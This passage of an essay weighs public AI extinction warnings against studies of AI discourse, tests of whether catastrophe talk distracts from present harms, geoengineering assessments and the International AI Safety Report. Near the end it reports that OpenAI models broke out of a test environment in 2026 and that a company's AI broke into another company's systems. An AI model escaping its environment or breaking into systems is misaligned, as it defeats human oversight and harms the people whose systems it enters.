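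Hinton's extinction estimate also combines a question about neural networks with questions about institutions, which is a reason to trust it less but not to assume it is too high. He has expected AI to progress too quickly on one question, but in 2023 he admitted to the opposite mistake on another, saying he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

### What support the public warnings offered

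Two groups of scholars have studied how prominent people talk about AI and what their statements are based on. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) covers 31 English-language texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared catastrophe, and five by critics of both camps; three presented several views. The researchers read the texts closely for recurring themes, compared the claims with technical research, and asked what kind of politics each claim encouraged.

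Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found four themes. Writers compared machine intelligence with human intelligence as though both could be measured on one scale. They described AI as acting by itself, which hides the people who build it and makes it unclear who is responsible when it goes wrong. They assumed a particular economic order, usually one of competing companies. They also insisted that time was short. Chief executives predicted human-level AI within a few years, with little evidence beyond impressive examples. Even the critics of both camps wrote that it was time to act, though against different dangers. The researchers worry most that voters have little left to decide if the technology is bound to arrive and the only choice is how fast to react.

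The analysis is better on politics than on technology. Some of its evidence concerns GPT-4, which did much worse on programming problems published after it was trained. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve newly written problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest. The scholars were right that writers in 2023 sounded surer than the evidence allowed, but their own confidence about what the systems could not do is now out of date.

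They concede that short texts for general readers leave out nuance. This matters for Yoshua Bengio, whom they quote saying in an interview that progress had "accelerated unexpectedly", because he had set out his reasons step by step elsewhere. Leaving the argument out of an interview is a problem mainly when no argument exists or when listeners never look for it.

Other critics have judged the extinction warnings by the standards of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that people who want to reach an understanding, rather than get their way, implicitly claim that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms they share with their listeners. These critics concluded from selected examples that the warnings meet none of these three standards.

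The critics' case on truth is weak. They argue that a mind can't be reduced to the workings of a brain, so engineers can't build a mind by copying a brain. But Bengio's argument depends only on a machine being very good at achieving goals, whether or not it has a mind in the philosopher's sense. On sincerity, they point out that Sam Altman warned about extinction while running a company that was trying to build the technology, and that the company lobbied to weaken European regulation. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't apply to Bengio, or to Hinton after he left Google, and the critics admit that some people who give these warnings believe them. On shared norms, they object that the warnings rely on Western ideas of individual freedom and on a disputed philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, but a person can want to avoid dying in the next thirty years without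 holding either.

In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI that Hinton and Bengio had signed. He said that he did not claim to be an AI expert, but that governments would ignore this "expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. There was no consensus. Yann LeCun, for one, disagreed, and hundreds of signatures under one sentence do not amount to hundreds of separate judgments. The signatories had said only that the risk deserved priority, but Dowden used their statement to end an argument.

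### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the 2023 warnings often objected less to their accuracy than to the attention they drew away from other problems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues responded to the pause letter by asking people to worry about the exploitative practices of AI companies instead of imaginary "powerful digital minds". Garibay-Petersen and colleagues add that talk of a threat to "humanity" makes it harder to see who is already worse off, such as badly paid data labelers in poor countries or job applicants rejected by a biased system. That can make it harder for these people to organize around their grievances.

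British policy gave the critics' argument some support. In September 2023, the month of Dowden's speech, the press reported that the government had disbanded its independent advisory board on data and AI ethics. Meanwhile, the government's new task force on advanced AI was hiring researchers to study the dangers of the most capable systems. On the eve of the government's AI safety summit that autumn, more than 100 organizations complained in an open letter that the event had sidelined the people most affected by AI.

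In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Everyone then rated how much various risks worried them.

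The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but they did not make them less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people were more concerned about these immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the study and used a large sample, so they would probably have detected a large distracting effect.

This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, in which the public can hold only one fear about AI at a time. It bears less on the versions the critics mainly had in mind. A person can add a second worry without giving up the first, but a newspaper has only one front page, a minister has a limited number of officials, and a foundation that funds work on extinction has less to spend on bias. The participants also read a few headlines and answered immediately, whereas the critics were describing months of coverage.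 The experiment varied the message, so it can't show what happens when a famous scientist delivers it.

Governments have a mixed record. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week as the British summit, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act on discrimination, workers' rights and fraud. Attention to one danger can bring attention to others, at least while the subject is new and officials are drafting rules for all of them. A proper test would compare budgets, legislative hearings and press coverage before and after the warnings.

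### Replacing testimony with assessments and investigations

In both fields, people have since produced evidence that readers can judge without relying on the reputation of whoever first raised the alarm. In 2009 Britain's Royal Society published *Geoengineering the climate*, in which a working group led by the oceanographer John Shepherd compared the main proposals on effectiveness, affordability, speed and safety. The group rated putting sulfur in the stratosphere highly on the first three and poorly on safety. Readers who had known only that a Nobel laureate took the idea seriously could now see its strengths and weaknesses. The group recommended that Britain spend about £10 million a year on research for ten years.

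Crutzen's call for research with safeguards was a few sentences long. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies described in more detail how to do the research and what the safeguards would be. Its report, *Reflecting Sunlight*, recommended $100 million to $200 million for research over five years, with public involvement and "exit ramps", or conditions for ending the program if the results were bad enough. It did not recommend deployment.

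These reports also have standing that people can misuse in the same way. A journalist who writes that "the Royal Society backs geoengineering research" is again citing a name rather than evidence. But a committee includes people who disagree, sends its draft to reviewers and publishes its reasons, so a skeptic can check them.

The International AI Safety Report serves a similar purpose for AI. Governments asked for it at the 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio chaired the report, and he and about 100 other experts published the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Bengio was already well known for fearing that people would lose control of AI, but the first edition records that experts disagreed widely about this, with some finding it implausible and others likely. It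 also covers fraud, bias, lost jobs and privacy at length, which partly answers critics who expected concern about extinction to push these issues aside.

An assessment can only be as good as the research it summarizes, and in 2023 there was little direct evidence of AI systems escaping human control. The incidents of 2026 changed that. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that July, the company and outside investigators published reports on what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. These reports describe particular systems at particular times, so they can't establish that AI will one day cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI controls much of the underlying data. But readers can compare the investigators' accounts with each other, which they couldn't do with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

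It is hard to say which of these would exist without the famous names. The Royal Society's report came three years after Crutzen's essay, and Parson and Keith count the essay among the causes of that period's assessments. But the National Academies had assessed geoengineering in 1992 without a laureate's prompting. Emissions kept rising for fifteen years after the essay, so the Academies would probably have returned to the subject by 2021 even without it.

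The AI report probably owes more to the standing of the scientists involved. The British government announced its summit about a week after the extinction statement, and ministers quoted the statement to justify their plans. ChatGPT alone might have brought governments together, but without the statement they could easily have met to discuss jobs and copyright instead. Besides Bengio, few people could have chaired the report with the trust of both computer scientists and ministers.

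The incident investigations depended least on anyone's prestige. When a company's AI breaks into another company's systems, customers, regulators and the victim all want an explanation, regardless of what Hinton said three years earlier. But the investigations also needed people who could read the agents' logs and knew what to look for. The outside investigators came from a small field of AI evaluation that grew quickly after 2023, and that year's warnings may have helped to recruit and pay them.
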